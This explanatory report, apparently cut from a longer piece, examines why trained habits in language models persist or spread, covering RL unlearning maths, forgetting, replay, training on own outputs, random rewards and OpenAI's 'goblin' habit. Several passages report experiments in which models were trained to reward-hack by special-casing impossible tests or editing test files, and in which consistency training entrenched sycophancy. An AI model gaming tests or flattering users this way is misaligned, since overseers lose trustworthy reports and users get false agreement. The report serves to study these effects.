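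Weight decay, also common in training, shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every step. It too changes behaviours that no reward affects, but it does not move the model back towards an earlier version. In the one-parameter case, it would pull θ towards 0, and so the share of closing questions towards 50%, even though the assistant started at 5%.

### Why entrenched habits are slow to unlearn

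Suppose the developer now penalises closing questions, so that r₁ − r₀ = −1 throughout. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.0099 at 99%, so the same penalty acts more weakly as the habit becomes more entrenched.

Treating training as a continuous process, called gradient flow, gives the time it takes to unlearn the habit. θ falls at the rate p(1 − p), so each small decrease takes a time proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which equals 2 + e^θ + e^(−θ). Adding up these times from the starting value of θ down to 0, where half of the answers still end with a question, gives

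T = 2θ + e^θ − e^(−θ).

Doubling the penalty halves the time, and the learning rate determines how many training steps make up one unit of time. The e^θ term dominates for strong habits, so the time grows roughly in proportion to the odds.

With supervised fine-tuning on answers that end without a question, the slope of the training objective is instead −p, which is steepest when the habit is strongest, and the time is only θ + 1 − e^(−θ). The table compares the two methods at the same learning rate.

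| Starting share of closing questions | Time to reach 50% with a penalty in RL | Time to reach 50% with supervised examples |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 13.3 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 108 | 5.6 |
| 99.9% | 1,013 | 7.9 |

The difference arises because RL depends on the model sampling a different kind of answer. At 99%, only one answer in a hundred lacks a closing question. If the algorithm subtracts the average reward, that rare answer accounts for 99% of the expected change in θ. Many algorithms compare several answers to the same prompt. In groups of eight, every answer would end with a question in 92% of the groups, leaving no answer without one for comparison. At a starting share of 90%, the figure is 43%.

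Random variation in the updates does not solve this problem. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) shows that when a learner puts all its probability on one action, both the expected update and its random variation are zero. A softmax learner never quite reaches that point, but its updates are tiny when it gets close.

With more than two actions, the delay can be extreme. In one simulation with five actions, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) reports that the learner stayed near an inferior choice for about 8 million iterations before escaping. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) attributes such delays to "self-trapping". When the learner samples an action even worse than its habitual choice, the update takes probability away from that action and gives most of it to the habitual choice,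 which is already the most probable. The probability of the best action can fall at first. Mei and Osband's remedy adjusts each update according to the action's advantage and how improbable the action was. For simple choice problems, they prove an upper bound on escape time that grows only logarithmically with the initial odds.

These calculations assume plain gradient steps and separate parameters. The widely used optimiser Adam rescales updates by their recent typical size, which may offset part of the slowdown. In a large network, training on other prompts can also weaken a habit. The times in the table are therefore a better guide to how unlearning slows down than to how many steps a language model would need.

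### Habits that outlasted their training signal

A direct way to test persistence is to train a model into a habit, train it further on other material, and then measure the habit again. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) includes a test like this for reward hacking, earning a reward in a way the developers did not intend. The experimenters first trained versions of two large open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, to cheat on programming tasks. They then fine-tuned both the cheating and the ordinary versions on documents about whether a grader and other authorities prefer list comprehensions or for-loops, two ways of writing a repeated operation in Python.

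The models were then tested again on the programming tasks, which contained a test that honest code could not pass. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b got past that test in 39% of attempts, compared with 16% for the ordinary version. It usually did so by writing code that made an exception for the impossible case, and rarely by editing the test file. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 edited the test file in 13% of attempts, while the ordinary version never did. There was no evident reason for the documents to favour cheating, so inertia is a plausible explanation, though the experiment was not designed to look for something that kept the behaviour in place.

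A habit can also outlast the signal that taught it because another part of training still depends on it. In *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, Shapiro (2026) modified a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to run its middle layers several times before answering. The model received a table of who passes to whom and had to work out, for example, where three passes from Ben would end. At first, training graded the model's internal state after every loop, so the model learned to carry out one pass per loop. For the last 1,000 steps, training graded only final answers.

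The model kept working step by step. It had learned to apply the rule once per loop rather than to find the answer and stop. On new problems of one to four passes, 625 of 640 internal states held the correct intermediate name. When Shapiro made the model run more loops than a problem needed, 357 of 384 extra states held the name that one more pass would give, and only one still held the answer.

This procedure arose partly because training included labels for the intermediate steps, and it persisted after those labels were removed. Grading the final answers probably maintained it, because the procedure still produced those answers and an update that damaged it would usually have lowered the score. It did not withstand later training on a conflicting task. When Shapiro trained the model to apply the rule in reverse, no version learned the new task while keeping both the original procedure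 and its general abilities.

### What remains when the behaviour has gone

Supervised training can remove a behaviour from a model's outputs long before it removes the underlying knowledge. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of loss using an artificial language they designed. Each symbol in its grammar can expand in several interchangeable ways, much as one idea can be expressed in different words. In one experiment, they trained a model on a grammar with six expansions per symbol, then fine-tuned it on text that used only three of them. The other three were absent from the fine-tuning text, but the training did not penalise them.

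At the start, about half of the expansions the model wrote were ones the new text left out. That share soon fell to nearly zero. But when Luo and colleagues put the missing expansions into a prompt, the model still represented them almost the same way as their synonyms and still used them to predict what came next. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

Training suppressed the output by pushing it consistently in one direction, so the parameters moved a distance proportional to ηt, where η is the learning rate and *t* the number of steps. The internal representations deteriorated because of noise from random differences between batches of text. Random movements partly cancel, so the distance grows only as η√t. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth should therefore make suppression take ten times as long and the loss of representations a hundred times as long.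 Results at three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest, followed this pattern.

Luo and colleagues also changed the training so that it stopped pushing against the missing expansions once they were improbable enough. The representations deteriorated on the same schedule, so continued suppression was not the cause. Adding a pull towards the original parameters delayed or prevented the loss, and strong enough weight decay hastened it. Something that no current training favours can therefore last a long time, but noise from unrelated updates eventually erodes it unless another force protects it.

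Luo and colleagues found a similar result in natural language when they trained a small model on English and French, then on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before step 100, but its representations of French deteriorated only after about that point. If the researchers reintroduced French text before then, the model recovered the language immediately, whereas relearning was much harder later. A similar pattern appeared with English and Turkish, but two existing models for writing code showed the delay between losing the output and losing the representations only in some cases. All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how the two timescales compare under RL.

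In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of facts that a model could no longer state. They taught the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After the last lesson, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts if each lesson had repeated the same statement, and 46% if each lesson had used 24 varied examples.

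In 54 cases in the repeated-statement runs, the model failed every question about a fact, but a median of 69% of the original gain in the statement's log-probability remained. For example, if learning a fact had raised the log-probability by 10, the remaining 6.9 would still make the statement about a thousand times as probable as it was before the lesson. In about two-thirds of their answers in these cases, the models gave the most recently taught fact instead.

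The traces may not be recoverable knowledge. O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the model could be made to answer correctly again, and they measured the probability of only one statement per fact. The model may also have suffered more general damage.

In a second experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, whether a model retained a fact depended mainly on later training. They taught the model one fact and then ten others, and varied the teaching method for the first fact and for the later ones independently. Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the first fact by 37.6 percentage points, while changing how they taught the first fact had no clear effect (an estimated −2.4 points). The size of the updates may explain part of the later training's effect, because lessons that repeated one sentence changed the parameters more.

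The speed of relearning is a better test of whether a trace is useful. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, as happens to some children after international adoption. After a switch from German to French, accuracy in predicting the next piece of a German word fell to 25.9%, close to the 25.4% measured with scrambled input in place of the speech, so the model had practically lost its German. Its French ended up as good as that of a model trained only on French.

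When Plantinga and colleagues taught these models German again, the models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had learned only French. Learning any earlier language might have helped, so the team also compared them with models that had switched from English to French, and the models that had first learned German needed 12.8% fewer steps. The traces of German were mainly in the first four of twelve layers, which process basic properties of sound. Swapping those layers with a French-only model's reduced the advantage most.

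Unlike the representations Luo and colleagues studied, these traces stopped fading and levelled off. Plantinga and colleagues suggest that the network reuses its early layers for French, so changing them would disturb everything built on top. If so, training on French maintains some of what training on German left behind, and inertia is not the only reason the trace persists.

If the invented assistant's rate of closing questions fell from 80% to 2%, the behaviour would have largely gone, but the developer still wouldn't know how soon it would return if a later reward happened to favour it. To test this, the developer could briefly train this model and a copy from before the original bonus with the same reward for closing questions, and compare how fast the questions spread in each.

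### Stored data that keep an old cause active

Training sometimes maintains a behaviour that seems to persist through inertia, because it still uses data from an earlier period. This reuse, which engineers call replay, is easy to overlook. Brennan and colleagues studied its effect in small neural networks that choose between completing a task and obeying a rule. The networks faced 144 situations with different stakes. In 60 of them, the first training environment never rewarded breaking the rule. After about 139 exposures to each situation, the networks moved to a second environment, which rewarded only completing the task.

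One kind of network learned to predict which action the environment would reward, and acted on its predictions. A version that trained only on the newest observation broke the rule with a probability above 0.97 in those 60 situations after an average of 3.5 exposures per situation in the new environment. Another version made the same number of updates but drew its examples from everything it had seen, and after 21 exposures its probability of breaking the rule was only 0.12.

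To an observer of the current environment, the second version would seem to obey the rule out of inertia, since nothing there rewards obedience. But about 139 of every 160 stored observations, or 87%, still came from the first environment, and the network kept training on them. A learner that simply counts past rewards, starting from even odds, would break the rule with probability

(1 + 21) / (2 + 139 + 21) = 0.136,

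which is close to what the network did.

Such a counting learner needs about as many new observations as it had old ones before rule-breaking becomes its more common choice. Occasional violations start much earlier. After 100 exposures in the first environment, the learner needs 100 in the second before it breaks the rule more often than not, but it has probably broken the rule at least once by the twelfth. A learner that keeps no record and moves a tenth of the way towards each new observation reverses within seven exposures, however long its earlier training lasted.

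Replay also protected the rule in networks that Brennan and colleagues trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. Networks trained with replay kept obeying the rule every time, while those trained without it were breaking it every time after ten exposures. That is surprisingly fast for such an entrenched habit, given how slowly the one-parameter model unlearns. It probably happened because one set of parameters served all 144 situations, so rewards for completing the task in some situations could change the choice in others.

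The comparison is imperfect evidence about maintenance because the networks with and without replay had also learned the rule differently. A cleaner test would train one network with replay, then continue training two copies in the second environment, one with the old data and one without. Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment on a language model, but their evidence so far comes from much smaller and simpler networks.

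Language-model developers also reuse stored material, including preference pairs, selected answers and old rollouts. Suppose the assistant's developer deletes the bonus from the reward code but keeps training on preference pairs from the month the bonus was in force. If the preferred answers usually end with a question, training on these pairs may maintain the habit. The developer can test this by training copies of the model further, with and without the old pairs.

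## Behaviours that persist because the model trains on its own outputs

Preference pairs written by an earlier version of a model can preserve its habits, and so can new data written by the current version. Suppose an assistant ends 80% of its answers with a question, and the developer fine-tunes it on 10,000 of its own answers, picked at random. About 8,000 of those answers end with a question, so the fine-tuning teaches the assistant to keep doing so at roughly the same rate.

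A simplified version of this loop shows when it only preserves a habit and when it makes the habit spread. In each generation, the current model writes *N* outputs, and the developer trains the next model only on them. Let *p* be the share of outputs that show the behaviour. The next model reproduces this share exactly, so if 83% of the outputs end with a question, each of its answers has an 83% probability of ending with one. A generation can be another round of training for the same model, or a new model trained on its predecessor's outputs. A round of real training usually changes a model less than this, so the numbers of generations below are not forecasts.

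### Neutral copying

Each output shows the behaviour with probability *p*, so if the developer uses all *N* outputs without selecting among them, the expected share in the next generation is also *p*. This is neutral copying, in which the loop passes the behaviour on without favouring it.

The actual share still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). For a habit at p = 80%, that is 4 percentage points with N = 100 outputs and 0.4 with N = 10,000. These deviations accumulate because each generation starts from the previous generation's share, not the original one. Biologists model genetic drift in the same way. Eventually the share reaches 0 or 1 and stays there, because the outputs used for training no longer contain any examples of the alternative.

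The probability that the habit's share *p* ends at 1 equals its starting value. The final share is either 1 or 0, so its expected value is the probability that it is 1. Neutral copying doesn't change the expected share, so that probability must equal the starting share. A habit that starts at 80% therefore has an 80% chance of taking over completely and a 20% chance of disappearing. Either outcome can take a very long time, because the expected value of p(1 − p) takes about 0.69*N* generations to halve, which is 69 generations with 100 outputs and 6,900 with 10,000. With datasets of ordinary size, neutral copying keeps a habit close to its current level for as long as anyone is likely to repeat the process.

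Neutral copying can look like inertia, but the two respond differently when the developer changes the training data. Under inertia, training hardly affects the habit of ending answers with a question. In neutral copying, each model learns the habit anew from the previous model's outputs, so replacing those outputs with text from elsewhere ends the habit in one generation. Reusing outputs is therefore a maintaining cause, even though it doesn't favour answers that end with a question.

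A mixture of the two kinds of data ends the habit more slowly. If a fraction *m* of the data is fresh and shows the behaviour at a rate *f*, then

p′ − f = (1 − m)(p − f),

so the gap to the fresh data's rate shrinks by a factor of 1 − m per generation. Suppose 5% of the fresh answers end with a question. With 10% fresh data, a habit at 80% falls to 31% in ten generations. With 1% fresh data, it is still at 73%.

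### A filter that favours the behaviour

Developers rarely train on a random sample of outputs. In rejection fine-tuning, for instance, they keep only answers that pass a check. Suppose 60% of the answers that end with a question pass, compared with 40% of the others. The filter then favours the questions by a factor of 1.5 and multiplies their odds by that factor in every generation:

p′ / (1 − p′) = 1.5 × p / (1 − p).

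After ten generations the odds are 57.7 times as high, which raises a behaviour from 1% of answers to 37%. Ten more generations would raise it to 97%. This can happen even if the check tests only for correctness, as long as answers with a closing question are correct more often than answers without one.

If the developer removes the filter after the first ten generations, only neutral copying remains, so the expected share stays at 37%. The filter originally caused the behaviour, but the reuse of outputs now maintains it. Similarly, withdrawing a bonus in RL leaves the frequency of a habit unchanged on average.

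A filter can't favour a behaviour the model never shows. If 1% of outputs show the behaviour, a batch of 100 contains no example 37% of the time. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this limit by rewarding models only for producing one exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which produced it in 3.52% of outputs at the start, reached 99.9%. The smaller Qwen2-1.5B started at 0.31% and reached only 0.71%. Giving partial credit for near misses helped at low starting rates, taking Qwen3-1.7B from about 0.5% to nearly 50%, compared with 10% under the all-or-nothing reward. Partial credit works by favouring something the model already does, such as writing a few of the right words.

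### Sampling that favours whatever is common

A behaviour can become more common even without a filter, because developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which makes a model's likelier choices even more likely. Sampling at temperature *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two alternatives, a temperature of 0.8 multiplies the log-odds of each, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1/0.8 = 1.25.

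If each new model learns from the previous model's outputs, sampled in this way, the effect compounds. After ten generations the log-odds are 9.3 times as large, which moves a behaviour's share further from the tipping point at 50%. A behaviour that starts at 60% ends at 98%, and one that starts at 40% ends at 2%.

| Starting share | Neutral copying (expected) | Filter with a factor of 1.5 | Sampling at temperature 0.8 |
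|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 37% | practically 0% |
| 40% | 40% | 97% | 2% |
| 60% | 60% | 99% | 98% |

*Shares after ten generations.*

A brief push across the tipping point therefore has lasting effects. A behaviour that starts at 45% falls to 13% after ten generations at temperature 0.8. If a filter that multiplies the odds by 1.5 is first applied for one generation, the share rises to 55%, and ten generations at temperature 0.8 then raise it to 87%. Applying the filter after the ten generations instead would raise the share only from 13% to 19%. This is path dependence, since the same events in a different order lead to different outcomes. With filters alone, the order would not matter, because each filter multiplies the odds by a fixed factor.

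A result from Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, connects the temperature to the filter. They study training in which developers draw rollouts from an altered version of the model, for example one that receives hints. Unless the developers correct for the change, training acts as though each reward were multiplied by

(probability under the altered model) / (probability under the original model).

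In one example, two answers are both correct and earn the same reward. A change to how the model samples raises the probability of one from 1% to 10% and lowers that of the other from 4% to 2%, so their effective rewards become 10 and 0.5. Lowering the temperature also changes sampling. For a behaviour at 60%, a temperature of 0.8 works like a filter that favours the behaviour by a factor of 1.11. At 90%, the factor is 1.73. The behaviour is self-reinforcing because its advantage grows as it spreads.

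A filter and a low temperature can also work against each other. Combining the filter's factor of 1.5 with the temperature of 0.8 moves the tipping point from 50% to about 16%. A behaviour that starts at 1% then dies out, although the filter alone would have raised it to 37%.

The tipping point also depends on how the model expresses the behaviour. Because temperature acts on particular tokens, a fixed formula can displace a more common behaviour that takes many forms. Suppose 60% of answers end with a question, in three equally common wordings, and 40% end with the same stock sentence, which is therefore the most common single ending. At temperature 0.8, the questions fall to 56% after one generation and below 1% after ten.

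Training a model on its own outputs is enough to preserve a behaviour, but the behaviour grows reliably only if there is also a bias towards it or towards whatever is common.

### Random rewards

RL with random rewards is close to neutral copying in a real model. The rewards don't depend on what the model's rollouts contain, so to a first approximation the expected change in any behaviour is zero.

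In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, by randomly giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers that matched labels known to be wrong raised it by 24.1 points.

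Training with random rewards also changed how the model worked, eventually raising the share of answers containing Python code from 65.0% to 95.6%. The model could not run the code, so it also wrote out the result it predicted. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for answers in ordinary language alone. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin by saying it would use Python, accuracy rose by 15 points without any training. The spread of code therefore probably explains much of the improvement, but not all of it, because the wrong labels still helped on MATH-500 when the team withheld the reward from answers containing Python.

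The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same prompt and subtracts their average reward. When rewards are random, if most of the answers with above-average rewards are correct, so are most of those with below-average rewards. The effects cancel, so the fact that most rewarded answers are correct doesn't explain why random rewards help.

Neutral drift could still produce such a rise in a single run. In the refitting model, a behaviour that starts at 65% reaches 100% in 65% of runs. Shao and colleagues also tried four reward probabilities between 0.1% and 70%, and in every case accuracy fluctuated at first and then rose. If drift in the use of code were the only cause, all four would still end high with probability 0.65⁴, or about 18%, so the four rises alone are weak evidence of a bias.

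When the reward probability was zero, every answer earned the same reward and nothing changed. Random rewards therefore count as an origin cause of the increase in code, since it would not have happened without them. But they did not favour code, so a developer who inspected the reward would find no preference for it.

### The dispute over clipping

Shao and colleagues proposed that the bias comes from clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how far one batch of rollouts can change the model. GRPO can make several updates on the same batch. Once a token's probability exceeds 1 + ε times its value when the model generated the batch, raising it further does not increase the objective.

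If ε is 0.2, a token with a probability of 2% reaches the clipping limit at 2.4%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points. A token at 70% can gain 14 points, and one at 85% never reaches the limit, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Clipping therefore leaves more room for already common choices to become more likely. However, a matching lower limit restrains decreases, so the net effect is harder to predict than this example suggests.

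To test the idea, Shao and colleagues removed clipping by switching it off, enlarging the batches used for each update, or generating fewer rollouts at a time. The last two changes left only one update per set of rollouts, so the probabilities had not changed since the rollouts were generated and there was nothing to clip. None of these runs reproduced the rise in code within 650 steps. Accuracy went up or down by chance across random seeds, as it would under neutral drift. The original paper left the exact mechanism open, but their February 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation.

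Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject that explanation. They calculate an upper limit on the clipping bias and conclude that the bias is not a meaningful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the model's outputs more predictable, much as a low temperature does, but more predictable outputs are not necessarily more accurate. They attribute the gains to the model's initial strength, because a model that is usually right produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. They also report gains in the Llama and QwQ model families, whereas Shao and colleagues found little or no benefit in the Llama models they tried.

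Qwen may also have seen the test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but had little effect on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, or harmed it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, rewards other than the true one changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data were collected.

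*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also finds little improvement on LiveMathBench, where the model shows no comparable sign of memorisation. The model improved on the same few questions whether training rewarded correct answers, incorrect answers or answers chosen at random. Memorisation is compatible with the idea that training amplifies existing behaviour, since the model could already recall answers, but it means a higher score need not reflect better reasoning.

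*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, partly because the studies use different prompts, models and clipping settings.

### Dependence on the starting model and the prompts

Experiments from 2026 varied the starting model and the prompts directly. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3. One came from the end of general pretraining. The other had trained on another 5 billion tokens of more selective material and solved 13.5% of arithmetic word problems, compared with 2.5% for the first. Both versions trained on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination.

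| Version that wrote the rollouts | Mean gain of the earlier version | Mean gain of the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later version gained more from either set of rollouts. Answer quality alone cannot explain this, because both versions were trained on the same answers. The outcomes also varied widely. With the earlier version's rollouts, the later version reached 80% in its best run but gained only 4.5 points on average, so citing only the best run would greatly overstate the usual effect of random rewards.

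Because the rollouts were fixed, the model's new outputs never entered its training data. At least some of the gain from random rewards therefore does not depend on a feedback loop. Random updates can bring out an ability the model already has, and training on its new outputs could then preserve or amplify that ability.

Mao and colleagues then replaced the text of the questions with random tokens. A version that started at 20.5% accuracy reached up to 68.5% on real problems after training on these prompts, as long as the prompts still included an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. When the prompts consisted entirely of random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction contained no answers, but it apparently led the model to produce mathematical reasoning that training could strengthen. Mao and colleagues also found gains on problems they had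 generated artificially, which memorisation of a public test cannot easily explain.

The range of prompts also matters. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts and reproduced the improvement. When they used 10,000 varied prompts from real conversations instead, the model improved only slightly on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another.

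Random rewards harmed OLMo 3 in both cases. After about 400 steps on 100 maths prompts, the fine-tuned version's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores for general knowledge and following instructions fell by only a few points. On a broad mixture of prompts, all three abilities collapsed at around the same number of steps, and the model's word choices became much less predictable.

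Clay and colleagues conclude that training on narrow prompts strengthens a model's existing tendencies, which helps if those tendencies are sound. The result for OLMo 3 fits this account poorly. A model that solves 86% of school problems presumably tends to use a correct method on most of them, and merely strengthening that tendency should have preserved it. The narrow training also repeated each prompt far more often, so the experiment does not separate the effect of prompt breadth from that of repetition.

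### Strategy amplification

When a reward does carry information, existing behaviours can spread because they work. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) studied this in a setting where they controlled which methods the model knew. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols, using examples that worked either forwards or backwards. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, which suits working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which suits working backwards.

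A model that had learned both methods at first chose between them at random. When RL rewarded correct final answers on harder problems, the model soon matched the method to the problem and reached at least 95% accuracy. Models that had learned only one method levelled off at around 60% or 50%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods appear.

The overall share of forward reasoning settled at about 50%, 75% or 90% when that percentage of the problems suited it. The model still worked backwards on the other problems, so it had not acquired a general preference for working forwards. A developer who tracked only the overall share might see it climb from 50% to 90% and wrongly suspect a runaway loop. The reward had in effect filtered the outputs separately for each kind of problem. Low-temperature sampling cannot explain this pattern, because it would not systematically turn an even choice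 into the correct one on both kinds of problem.

Small verbal habits can spread through the same mechanism. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a base model with its RL-trained counterpart on 120 competition problems. They had the base model write the answers but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the improvement from RL. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35% by itself. Rewarding correct answers can therefore reinforce such an opening, even though it looks like a mannerism.

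Amplification can also displace rarer approaches. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) finds that RL makes a model more likely to solve a problem on one attempt, but that the base model solves a wider range of problems when given many attempts. Kim and Barke report a similar narrowing when a model's few successes come from a small number of problems, and find that guided rollouts can delay or prevent it.

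This narrowing is not inevitable. Clay and colleagues raised a model's success rate on one competition problem from 3.9% to 10.2% by rewarding only the correct final answer. When they gave credit for each correct intermediate step, the rate reached 92.2%, and some of the solutions combined partial steps differently from the worked solution they had used elsewhere in the experiment. Every step in such a solution may already be familiar to the model, but RL can still make the model often produce a combination of steps that it had hardly ever produced before.

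### Consistency training

Some methods use a model's agreement with itself as the training signal. The model might write several answers and learn from the one to which it assigns the highest probability, or revise a draft and learn from the revision. These methods need few human labels, but the signal can favour a bad answer as easily as a good one.

At the UK AI Security Institute, Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on 108 models fine-tuned to misbehave. Five of the methods have the model generate new training answers, and the other two train it to respond alike to a plain prompt and to a version with a misleading cue. The models had one of four faults:

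- **Reward hacking**, such as writing code that works only for the test cases.
- **Emergent misalignment**, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as risky financial advice, leads to broadly harmful behaviour.
- **Reliance on a spurious correlation**, such as judging a restaurant review by whether it mentions ambiance.
- **Sycophancy**, here confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

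The methods did not entrench most of these faults. Reward hacking declined in 63% of runs, emergent misalignment in 72%, and reliance on spurious correlations in 50%, the rate expected by chance. Sycophancy declined in only 25% of runs, and having the model revise its own drafts raised sycophancy by an average of 7.8 percentage points. Each run had only one round of generating data and retraining, so the results do not show whether such increases would build up over repeated rounds.

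Africa and Mani prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show it. In practice, the chance of a fault usually differed by less than 10 percentage points between low-scoring and high-scoring answers. Using one answer without selection reduced reward hacking about as much as choosing among several, so selection was not the main reason for the decline.

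In the control closest to plain copying, the model wrote one answer per prompt and trained on it. Sycophancy changed by −0.7 points on average and emergent misalignment by −0.8, both near the zero change expected if copying is neutral. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points, so training on its own answers was not neutral in that case. Africa and Mani think the main cause is a difference between the answers used for training and those the model usually gives.

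However, the control did not test copying alone, because the model always picked the most probable next token. In the refitting model, this extreme form of low-temperature sampling would immediately turn a 60% habit into a 100% habit. The small change in sycophancy would still make sense if the model almost always gave in on some prompts and almost never on others, because picking the most probable token would then change little.

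Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy grew under the other methods because it is a more uniform behaviour. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of agreement and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. This fits the example of the stock sentence, which gained on questions with several wordings. A smaller and a larger model's answers to the same prompts differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because it does not measure how much one model's answers vary from sample to sample.

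Earlier training also changed the outcome. On average, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in Llama base models and lowered it by 0.2 points in Llama versions already trained to follow instructions. The two methods that train a model to respond alike with and without a misleading cue had the largest effects. The one that matches the model's internal activations cut reward hacking by 55.2 points but raised sycophancy by 18.8. Earlier work had found that both methods reduce sycophancy in ordinary models, which usually answer honestly when the prompt has no misleading cue. The models in this study were often sycophantic even without the cue, so the methods trained them to be sycophantic with it too.

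## A documented case: the goblin habit in OpenAI's models

The consistency-training experiments had only one round of generating data and retraining. A company that releases successive models may reuse their outputs as training data many times. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes a habit that may have spread partly in this way, its models' growing tendency to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. One user, quoted in Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026), got an answer that described ovens as "filthy little goblins".

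### How OpenAI traced the habit

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so both words may still have been rare. The rise did not alarm the company at the time, and OpenAI concedes that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1.

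A larger rise with GPT-5.4 led to a second investigation. ChatGPT users could then choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt, a set of instructions that accompanies the whole conversation. In this prompt, OpenAI asked for a playful and wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing mentions by responses for each group gives

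(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78.

A Nerdy response therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblins as any other response.

This ratio does not show that training was responsible. The prompt asks for playful language, which OpenAI accepts as part of the explanation, and people who choose a nerdy personality may talk more about fantasy games. Giving the same prompt and questions to a copy of the model from before the personality training would show how many of the goblin mentions came from the prompt alone. The ratio also does not explain the third of all mentions that came from responses without the personality.

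### The reward under the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI explains the habit in three steps: a reward made creature words more common under one prompt, the habit spread to other prompts, and training on the models' own outputs reinforced it. The evidence differs for each step.

OpenAI trained the Nerdy personality using a reward signal designed to encourage its style. The investigators used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that contained neither. Using the same task matters because some tasks might both prompt mentions of goblins and earn high scores for unrelated reasons. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward tended to be higher for rollouts with the creature words.

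OpenAI does not say how large the difference in scores was or how many datasets there were. The comparison also does not show whether the reward favoured the words themselves or something that accompanied them. If it favoured playful metaphors, and those metaphors often included goblins, the scores would look the same. The investigators could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same answer and scoring it again.

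Either kind of preference would have made the word "goblin" more common, because RL reinforces whatever high-scoring rollouts have in common. The difference matters more for fixing the habit. If the reward favoured playful metaphors in general, a developer who penalised goblins and kept the rest of the reward might soon have a model that overused some other creature in its metaphors.

Laboratory experiments support the idea that a biased reward can produce a habit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on scores from a deliberately biased judge. They tried four biases on each of two datasets. The biases towards certain wording and towards answers that praised themselves led to reward hacking on both datasets. After a certain point in training, the biased score kept climbing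 while an unbiased score levelled off or fell.

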